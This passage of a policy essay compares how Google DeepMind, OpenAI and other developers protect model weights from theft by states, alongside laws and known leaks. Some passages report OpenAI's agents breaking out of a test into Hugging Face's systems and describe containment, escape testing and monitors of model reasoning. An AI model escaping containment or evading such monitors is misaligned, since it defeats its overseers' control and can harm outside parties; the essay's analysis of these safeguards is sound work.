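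Google devised "Security Level 2+" itself. RAND's SL2 is meant to stop a single professional hacker with up to $10,000 to spend. Google's level adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Examples of these measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, searches of training data for signs of tampering, and a round-the-clock team that responds to intrusions.

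RAND assigns most of these extra attackers to SL3, so 2+ shares some of SL3's aims. 2+ is also meant to address insiders, whom Anthropic's ASL-3 largely excludes. Google suggests that its testers imitate advanced persistent threats, which often work for states, but in its list of changes it says the new level is meant to protect against insiders and non-state actors.

Google raised its recommended level without changing its reasons. It still argues that the people most likely to use a model for weapons lack a crime syndicate's ability to steal it. That was a reason to stop at level 2, but it does not explain why Google now wants protection against well-resourced criminals. The reasoning about cyberattack is word for word the same as in version 3.0.

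### How the framework changed

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, with rough equivalents on an early version of RAND's scale. At the highest level, which it compared to RAND's fifth, people would generally have no access to the weights, and special hardware would make flaws hard to exploit even for well-funded attackers. Google had not yet decided which models needed which level.

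Google promised that if a model reached the warning stage before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to ensure that the model did not cross a threshold without suitable security.

In February 2025, version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) replaced the company's own security levels with RAND's and assigned one to each threshold. The highest level it recommended was SL4. It now said that a response plan "may involve" putting development on hold.

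Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released in September, lists conditions under which Google will consider a model safe enough to develop further or deploy, but does not mention a hold. The conditions imply that Google would stop if a model failed to meet them, but Google has several ways to meet the condition on security.

The threshold for SL3 also changed. In 2024, a model met it if it "could" significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, a model met it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the example was a doubling of overall progress. Since version 3.0, the model must already have been used to accelerate progress, and Google gives no figure.

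A rival state would want such a model as soon as the model could speed up research, perhaps months before Google's own results showed the speedup. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to get early warning, which may shorten this delay.

Version 3.1 was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe and have no recommended security level.

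### The argument about cyberattack

In version 3.1, Google names states as possible thieves only in the row on cyberattack. It writes that models which greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It then argues that higher security is "likely not warranted", because defenders could respond to a theft with automated cyberdefence, society could adapt, and the added security would hinder innovation.

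Google had been less definite in version 2.0. It wrote that a stolen model could help attackers strike governments and critical infrastructure more cheaply, but that defences might improve as well. It called the net harm from a theft "relatively ambiguous" and gave this as a reason against stricter security.

The argument fits how Google measures the danger. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it studied several major cyberattacks with experts, estimated the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could reduce it. By this measure, the harm from a stolen model is the damage done by cheaper attacks, much of which better defences could plausibly offset.

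Google has put some of this into practice with Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026. The company gave trusted cyberdefenders early access and planned to let them use a version without the usual restrictions on hacking, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google says the model can find, confirm and repair serious flaws without human help, and that it found one in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

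Defenders had a head start of only about two weeks before Google opened the model to subscribers and developers worldwide, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Repairs can take longer than that. Google did not say whether anyone had fixed the hospital software, and at the time of the announcement it was still checking more than 800,000 lines of operating-system code that its AI agents had rewritten.

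A theft before release could remove even that head start. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Google limited early access because it was wary of the model falling into the wrong hands. If restricting access for two weeks was worthwhile, keeping the weights from a hostile state for longer should have some value too.

The argument has a bigger flaw for a strategy that needs a lead over those states, because cyberdefence can limit the damage from a stolen model but cannot restore the lead. Google also considers only the danger from cyberattacks in this row, although anyone who stole Argon's weights would also gain its ability to write software and handle legal and financial work.

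Slower innovation, however, is a serious objection to strict security for anyone who wants a lead, because it shortens that lead. Suppose strict security slowed the leader's progress by 10 percent. Over a year, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months. In the earlier example, a theft permanently removed 17 months from an 18-month lead. Strict security would therefore save more of the lead than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of such a theft that year by more than about 7 percentage points.

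A leader only six months ahead would lose five months to the same theft, so the security would have to reduce the chance of theft by 24 percentage points. Google's judgement is therefore easier to defend for today's short leads than for the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. The 10 percent is only an illustration. Google does not estimate the cost of higher security, although its conclusion depends on that cost.

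### Models that do AI research

Google's reasoning about AI research is closer to the concerns of a lead strategy. Google warns that a thief could use a stolen model that accelerates research to develop "yet more powerful models", with effects that might last a long time. It recommends nothing higher than security level 3 because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, and thinks the weights alone would be less useful.

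This is partly right, since a thief would need time to fit the model into its own work. But a rival laboratory already has workflows for AI research, and a spy who could reach the weights might also be able to copy the software around them, which is far smaller than the multi-terabyte weights file.

At level 4, Google accepts that security may substantially hinder innovation. It thinks a thief with enough chips could quickly use a model that fully automates research to build much stronger ones, and that this could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against the resulting "potentially superhuman" systems. Like Anthropic's recommendation for automated research, Google's does not extend to protection against the top-priority state operations that such a model might attract.

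### How far the recommendations bind Google

Google recommends the levels to every developer, as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". When one of its own models crosses a threshold, Google will accept the model's security if it reaches the recommended level or if Google "otherwise" judges it adequate.

One possible reason for judging a model's security adequate is that it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar abilities or risks. Suppose three companies had models that accelerated research and all three protected them at SL2. Google recommends SL3 for such models, but each company could call its own security adequate by pointing to the other two.

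The test makes some sense, as does Anthropic's argument against acting alone, but the test gives no company a reason to go first. It also requires Google to know how well its competitors protect their weights, and they do not publish this in detail. In version 3.1, Google added that it may also consider measures "already in place".

Google can also accept weaker protection if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. A rival could then download the model. This may do little harm to a lead if the model is well behind the best ones, but Google's test does not require this.

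Google follows the goals and principles of each level on the RAND scale but not the concrete measures that RAND lists. This is reasonable, because RAND offered those measures only as information and techniques change quickly, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed list to check. Google's footnotes mention measures that each level "may include", such as preventing any one person from accessing the weights alone at level 3 and isolating the weights at level 4.

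Google most emphasizes that other developers need to act. It writes that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that its recommendations in general will have limited value to society unless the whole field follows them. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) calls this a collective-action problem, in which one developer's security is worth much less if others leave similar models unprotected.

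The argument is strong for weapons and cyberattacks. A terrorist needs only one capable model, and if a Chinese company offers one for download, Google's security makes little difference. Protecting a lead over China requires less cooperation, because it depends only on the security of the few developers whose models are ahead of China's. An agreement among those developers could therefore protect the lead even if the rest of the field ignored Google's recommendations.

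### What Google discloses about its models

According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level. The recommended security level applies only once a model reaches the critical level.

Google is less certain about Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's summary of its safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". The framework recommends level 2+ for every threshold for misuse by people. On AI research, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work are becoming automated. That suggests Google does not think Argon needs level 3. If so, the framework recommends at most level 2+ for Google's newest model, and that level is not designed to stop states.

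A model that crosses no threshold has no recommended level, even if it is the best in the world. Google says that its overall security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and that it regularly tests its infrastructure by simulating attacks. It also calls its security measures "state-of-the-art". But Google does not say in version 3.1 which RAND level it has reached, or whether it could stop a state from stealing its models.

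Punto Informatico describes a different kind of protection for Argon, including refusals of dangerous requests, three layers of defence against attempts to bypass restrictions, and a monitor for AI agents that depart from their instructions. These measures would do little to stop someone who had stolen a copy of the weights.

Put to the framework and to Google's announcement of its second version, the five questions get these answers:

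| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Yes | No, only "unauthorized actors" | No | In part: other developers must act too | No |
| *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | Yes, in the row on cyberattack | No | In part: other developers must act too | In part: a thief could advance faster, but Google does not discuss a lead |

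### Outside criticism and the case for proportion

A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher security level and considers it especially valuable now that more people recognise insiders as a serious risk for AI companies. The writer calls the new version of the framework a "meaningful improvement". The analysis does not discuss theft by states.

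Google gave the change little publicity. It announced version 3.1 in a note added to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025). The note describes the new tracked levels and the more detailed account of risk management but doesn't mention the stronger security.

The GovAI team member mainly criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. Google does not specify who can block a release, what happens when its teams disagree, or when outside experts must be involved. This matters for security because Google decides for itself whether protection below the recommended level is adequate. The team member suggests that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports. Mowshowitz found Argon's 217-page safety report frustrating because he often could not tell what its scores meant.

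Google's case for matching security to risk is sound in principle. Strict security makes a model harder for researchers to work with and for customers to use. A company that applied it to every model would create these difficulties even where a theft would do little harm. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework*, Google says ranking the dangers helps it identify where the strongest protection is needed. It also warns that building such protection takes time and urges developers to move faster towards common standards.

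A country trying to keep a lead would also want proportionate security, but it would give the strongest protection to the model furthest ahead of its rivals' best, even if that model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. Often this would be a model the developer had not yet released. Google leaves room for this by noting that "other risk management and security considerations" may lead to stricter protection than the framework specifies, but it does not say whether competition with other states is one of them.

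## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, other developers and the legal minimum

Google links most of its thresholds to a RAND level, so readers can tell roughly which attackers it has in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has no such scale. It covers three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and a Critical model could open a new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

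| Kind of ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
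| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches High capability must have security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard. When OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, it had not yet written a Critical standard, and it promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached Critical capability until it had specified one.

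### Who the High controls should stop

The High standard lists security practices. Staff get only the access their jobs require, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also encrypts data, isolates workloads, vets suppliers, keeps security staff on call day and night, and has outside auditors check the controls.

OpenAI designed these practices to protect against "external and internal adversaries". An external adversary could be anyone from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service, and OpenAI does not specify which of them it expects to stop. The framework does not name states as possible thieves, use RAND's levels or mention the theft of weights.

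OpenAI aligns its controls with general security standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. An auditor can confirm that a company follows such a standard, but a certificate does not show how the company would fare against a state's top-priority operation. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on version 2, it is "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these", and the practices point in the right direction but lack ambition and accountability.

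OpenAI was clearer about the purpose of security in the first version, from December 2023, where it promised to tailor its security to models with High or Critical risk "to prevent model exfiltration". OpenAI removed the phrase from version 2 and does not list the removal among the twelve key changes.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that speeds up AI research needs only the High controls until it reaches Critical, whereas Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is very high. One way to meet it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks, and to keep this up for several months. The earlier examples assumed that a thief would take two months to bring a stolen model into use, and a developer at this threshold could build two more generations in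 that time. But the thief would have a model that could automate AI research, and a state with enough chips might soon progress almost as fast.

### A promise to stop

As written, OpenAI's promise to halt is stricter than its competitors' current policies. Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026, and Google no longer mentions pausing development. However, OpenAI writes the Critical standard itself, so it could end a halt by specifying a standard that did not cover states.

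The rule for developing a model further has also changed. The first version allowed it only if the model's risk was High or lower with safeguards in place. Since version 2, the framework has required OpenAI to specify a Critical standard and apply safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards meet this requirement, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision.

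OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This makes some sense for preventing catastrophes, since criminals could use the other model anyway. If the other developer were Chinese, Beijing would also have less reason to steal from OpenAI. But an American developer's model would give Beijing a second target, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would leave the American lead more exposed to theft.

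### Astra reaches Critical

GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the promise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It was introducing stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

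OpenAI did not say whom the extra protection for the weights was meant to stop, or describe it in enough detail to place it on RAND's scale. Still, OpenAI made a real sacrifice for security. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some Astra training and testing met the requirements but a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

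On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser. OpenAI also said it considered the safeguards sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after introducing new safety and security requirements.

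Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the promise. The company did not halt all development of Astra between 7 August and 1 September. For most of that time, it could say that Astra was only possibly Critical. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties, cites the company's practice of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. By that practice, the halt should have begun on 7 August, unless the new requirements already counted as a Critical standard.

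The new requirements may have counted as the standard OpenAI had promised to specify. OpenAI had not promised to publish that standard, and it let work continue only where the requirements were met. But outsiders cannot tell what the standard was or whether it dealt with states.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026 it still planned to revise the framework, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions without announcing a new version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue.

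### Keeping the model in

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the security work that followed was about containing models. OpenAI lists two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people might use it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. *Path to Astra* does not mention that somebody might steal the weights.

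OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would do little to stop someone who had stolen the model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a thief with the weights could retrain Astra to refuse less. OpenAI also uses software that watches for abuse and sets tighter limits on risky accounts, but these defences run on its own servers and would not apply to a stolen copy.

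OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders later. A state that stole the weights could use those abilities without OpenAI's permission. It could even use the stolen model to make further thefts easier, since OpenAI's framework includes the company's own infrastructure among the things a Critical model might be used to hack.

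The system card that OpenAI published with Astra comes a little closer to the subject. Its opening summary, the *Safety Overview*, lists "stricter isolation" and "checkpoint encryption" among the steps to secure Astra's internal development. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Encryption makes a stolen copy useless to a thief who lacks the key, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controlled that computer might still get them.

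Some of the measures OpenAI uses to contain its models also help protect them from theft. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced the permanent access rights that an intruder could exploit, and designed its network so that breaking into one workload would not open a route to the internet. A spy trying to copy several terabytes would need such a route, as would a runaway model.

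By November OpenAI had rebuilt its research systems so that whole training clusters could be cut off from the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also argued that developers should train frontier models with "no live internet access". In May 2026 Anthropic had doubted that it could adopt network isolation, an SL5 measure, within one or two years, but OpenAI seems to have taken a large step towards it within months, mainly out of fear of its own models.

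That step alone does not amount to SL5. OpenAI tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to escape, but these tests would not show whether a foreign service could bribe an engineer or tamper with a supplier's hardware. OpenAI also uses AI systems to monitor its models' reasoning and actions for signs of data theft and other violations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. An employee copying files by hand would leave no model reasoning to monitor, although OpenAI is also improving its ordinary security logs.

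OpenAI's experience gives some idea of the burden of security, which Google did not estimate. The company says monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitors. It also paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the earlier example, a developer six months ahead would lose five months to a theft. By that measure, a full two-week setback would be worth it if the new defences cut the chance of such a theft by 10 percentage points. The monitoring will keep using computing power after the two weeks, but it will also keep protecting the models.

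Four outside firms, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, have agreed to assess how OpenAI's models behave and how well OpenAI monitors that behaviour, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can get saved copies of models and source code when they need them, so OpenAI has more people to vet. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that Cathedral Systems will help look for weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure. If OpenAI published Cathedral's findings, they would be more useful for judging the risk of theft than those of the four firms.

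### Where OpenAI does discuss stolen models

OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), discusses both the lead and the danger of theft. OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread around the world, and wants democracies to turn their "temporary capability lead" into lasting defences before malicious actors catch up. It also calls preventing unauthorised access to a model and its weights one of the most important safety controls, and wants internal security that reduces the risk of "leaks, theft, unauthorized replication, or distillation by malicious actors".

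OpenAI does not connect the two passages, although a theft before release would take away the defenders' head start. OpenAI expects the lead to end anyway, so its plan depends less on long-term security than Anthropic's does, and a few months of good protection might be enough.

OpenAI mentions increasingly sophisticated state-backed hacking as a general danger in the plan's introduction, but the security chapter describes the thieves only as "malicious actors". OpenAI is more explicit about insiders. It wants to take the risk of a compromised employee as seriously as an outside attack, so it is tightening access and record-keeping. It also wants governments to share intelligence about attackers faster.

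The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, is more specific about how the company protects weights. OpenAI lists encryption during storage and transfer, approval by several people, detailed logs and limits on how quickly staff can query an unreleased model. It screens employees and contractors and watches for unusual behaviour. OpenAI again names insiders but no outside attacker.

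Put to these texts, the five questions get few clear answers:

| Text | Names theft of weights | Names states as thieves | Says how good protection is | Says whether a company can manage alone | Says what a theft would do to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* version 2, April 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, April 2026 | Yes | Only as "malicious actors" | No | In part: it wants outside testing and government intelligence | No |
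| *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | In part: unauthorised access to weights | No | No | No | No |
| *Path to Astra*, September 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Google are more open about theft by states in their safety frameworks than in their strategy texts, while OpenAI is the reverse. Altman made stolen weights the first concern of his 2024 coalition proposal, and Lehane named China as a thief in March 2025. The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published a month later mentions neither stolen weights nor China.

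### xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Four other large American developers published safety frameworks in 2025. xAI aimed to stop motivated non-state thieves. Microsoft wanted to protect its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It left protection for critical-risk models to further work, much as OpenAI did. Amazon wrote of a malicious actor who might remove a model's safeguards. Meta promised protection against hacking and exfiltration but didn't specify by whom. For its most dangerous models, it promised this only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

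xAI's clause is the easiest to interpret, because it has a clear upper limit. A reader of Amazon's or Meta's framework might assume that states were covered, since an intelligence service is certainly malicious and certainly hacks. None of the four made a clear promise to stop one. These clauses matter even to a company with better security, because a state can choose the easiest target whose model is good enough.

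### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify a level of protection or a kind of attacker, so a company can comply by describing defences that would stop only criminals. The company can also leave out details to protect its security. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required protection against state-backed groups.

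SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which OpenAI summarises as including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A state that stole a model to catch up in AI might cause neither. The law's reporting requirements are similarly limited, because the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A theft that erased an American lead without hurting anyone would not qualify on that ground.

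New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. The main difference for incidents is that developers will have 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days.

The European Union asks companies to say more about attackers. In the security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories agree to define which attackers their security should stop. These must include at least non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The list doesn't mention states, and the attackers it names are therefore close to those in RAND's SL3, which covers criminals and insiders.

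The wording about expected attackers could still cover states. Whether it does depends largely on how the EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, interprets the clause. A company that has told the White House that China steals American AI would struggle to tell a European regulator that it expects no such attack. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

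OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its published framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the longer framework that the EU code calls for. The headings in its list of security measures closely follow the code's. The longer version may name the attackers OpenAI has in mind, but the public cannot check. The law has still had some effect, since this document, written to meet legal requirements, describes the protection of weights more concretely than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI presents as going beyond those requirements.

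In March 2025, OpenAI asked for an exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models. It has since asked for stricter rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face incident, says governments should require frontier developers to "secure the systems they control". Its examples are escapes by OpenAI's own agents. California has sued the company over such incidents, which Attorney General Rob Bonta described to the press as a "loss of control".

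The EU code is also stricter than SB 53 on reporting theft. A signatory must tell the AI Office within five days about a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The report does not go to the public, and a company can report only a theft it has noticed.

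## Evidence on how well the laboratories are protected

In August 2026 Anthropic admitted that no leading AI developer could stop the most capable states from stealing its models. Outside specialists mostly agree, but they cannot inspect a laboratory's defences and have to judge from conversations with staff, published policies and the few break-ins that have become public.

### Estimates of the current level

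In *Security*, a conference talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while others were much further behind. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which includes security staff from the laboratories, so she is better informed than most outsiders. But she presented the estimate as her own and said it was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

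Three other texts give a level of protection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* states its view as fact, while *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls its figure for OpenAI a guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 online essay, argues that companies should protect their internal models more strongly than their public ones.

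| Source | Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most laboratories between SL2 and SL3 | Her own impression |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | July 2025 | No company at SL3 | Assertion |
| *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* | 2025 or later | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind at SL2 | A guess for OpenAI; Google DeepMind's own claim, which the post finds credible |
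| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026 | Leading companies at about SL3 | The author's judgement |

None of these figures comes from an audit. They also cannot show whether security improved between 2025 and 2026, because the people who made the estimates may have applied the scale differently. For example, SL3 covers insiders as well as crime syndicates, so one author might give SL3 to a laboratory that could stop the syndicates but not its own engineers, while another might give it SL2.

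A few SL4 measures are not enough to bring a laboratory to SL4, since an attacker needs only one weak point. *Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies one such measure at Anthropic, a restriction that lets its machines run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it enforces this limit through the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

The disagreement matters little to a rival state because all four sources put the laboratories they assess below SL4, the level meant to stop an intelligence service's routine operations.

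Specialists agree more about defence against the most capable attackers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, writes that the United States is years away from being able to protect frontier models against hostile states, and that no existing facility could both defend one from a top-priority state operation and make full use of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* adds that, without a change of course, Security Level 5 will probably arrive only after AI has begun to automate AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more cautiously that data centres "may be unable" to withstand the strongest attackers.

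In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls that in 2022 the team had two people, both part-time. Anthropic has since built a much larger security programme.

Thiergart and Nevo both want more spending on security, and an alarming estimate helps their case. Anthropic has good reason to present its defences favourably, so its agreement with them about the threat from states is stronger evidence.

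### What SL5 would require

In March 2026 the task force issued version 0.1 of its standard. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in more isolated zones within that network, called "weight enclaves". Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that staff had tested and signed. Researchers would not be able to write and run code interactively inside it.

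Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave, though the standard sets no figure. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to leave. The limit would slow legitimate traffic too, so a company training one model across several sites would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible.

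The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They would have shielding against radio leakage, double doors to control access, and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest internal clearance would have to be present at all times.

The chips are harder to secure. An SL5 chip must keep its data secret even from the computer that houses it, and must resist attack by someone who opens it up. Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depend on the host computer's processor to keep data secret, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. A developer would have to persuade chip makers to add these protections before the design was finished, years before delivery. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still described hardware protection for weights as something that could be done.

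Version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues leave most ordinary security controls, and defences against AI systems that try to escape, to later versions. MATS's page for prospective research trainees, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists implementation guidance and work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology among the next steps.

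Several open questions could change the design:

- Can a private company vet its staff well enough, or does it need the government's help?
- Can anyone secure long-distance links between sites against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers?
- Can a company reliably detect training data that an attacker has tampered with?
- Does it mean much if a company's own security chief certifies its buildings?

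The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Laboratories could then delay the expense until they needed the protection, but a company that waited for a model to become dangerous would leave that model exposed for up to six months.

Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 mainly for laboratories close to fully automating AI research. Anthropic thinks its systems could reach that point in early 2027. If both forecasts hold, models that a rival state would badly want to steal will exist for about a year or more before any laboratory can switch SL5 on.

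Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the government to own them and run them with companies, as it does with the national laboratories. He also wants American intelligence and military hackers to attack important AI systems every quarter, because commercial testers cannot reproduce a state's methods. The defender would have to spend many times the $1 billion attack budget that RAND assumes, although the money would also pay for a working data centre.

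A government could not apply its own security rules to the laboratories unchanged. Thiergart said that American security clearances took too long for the AI industry and that many technical staff were not US citizens. Strictly separating staff into small groups that each know only part of the work would reduce productivity too much. A developer that lost many researchers by tightening security might lose its lead even if nothing was stolen.

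The standard also shows that security staff at the laboratories take state attackers seriously. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former chief at Google DeepMind for their contributions, though they say this does not imply endorsement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not name states as possible thieves, even though the company's security chief contributed to this standard, which is almost entirely about state attackers.

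### Known intrusions and leaks

The documented cases involve research secrets and access to models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes every case in the table except the Google one.

| Case | What got out | Who was responsible | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Private information about its technology, through its internal messaging system | A hacker, reportedly a private individual | Press reports in July 2024; OpenAI had told only its staff |
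| Google, 2022–2023 | More than 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputers | Linwei Ding, an employee | Criminal charges in March 2024 |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Details of the unreleased Mythos Preview; source code for Claude Code | Anthropic, by mistake | The material itself became public |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | A group that got in through a contractor's access | Reports of the breach; the essay does not say when Anthropic disclosed it |

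The public learned of the OpenAI intrusion at least six months, and perhaps a year and a half, after it happened. An account of internal discussions could help a rival improve its own models but would not give it a copy of OpenAI's.

The Google case is the best documented because it went to trial. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said Ding copied files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. While he was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his badge so he seemed to be at work. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the files covered designs for Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

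Whether Ding was working for a state is less clear. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of the conviction in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge's ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" that the Chinese government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a sentence one day short of a year.

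The US government later treated the case as more than a private crime by imposing sanctions, which Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

He took no model weights, but his files could weaken the argument that a shortage of chips would hold China back. Plans for chips and supercomputers might help a rival get more from the hardware it can make, although the rival would still need factories that can produce advanced chips.

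The Mythos case came closer to the theft of a model. Outsiders gained access to the model through a contractor on the day Anthropic opened it to selected partners. They used the model while it ran on Anthropic's systems, so the company could presumably cut them off. But an intelligence service could have recruited or hacked the same contractor.

### Why the lack of reported thefts is weak evidence

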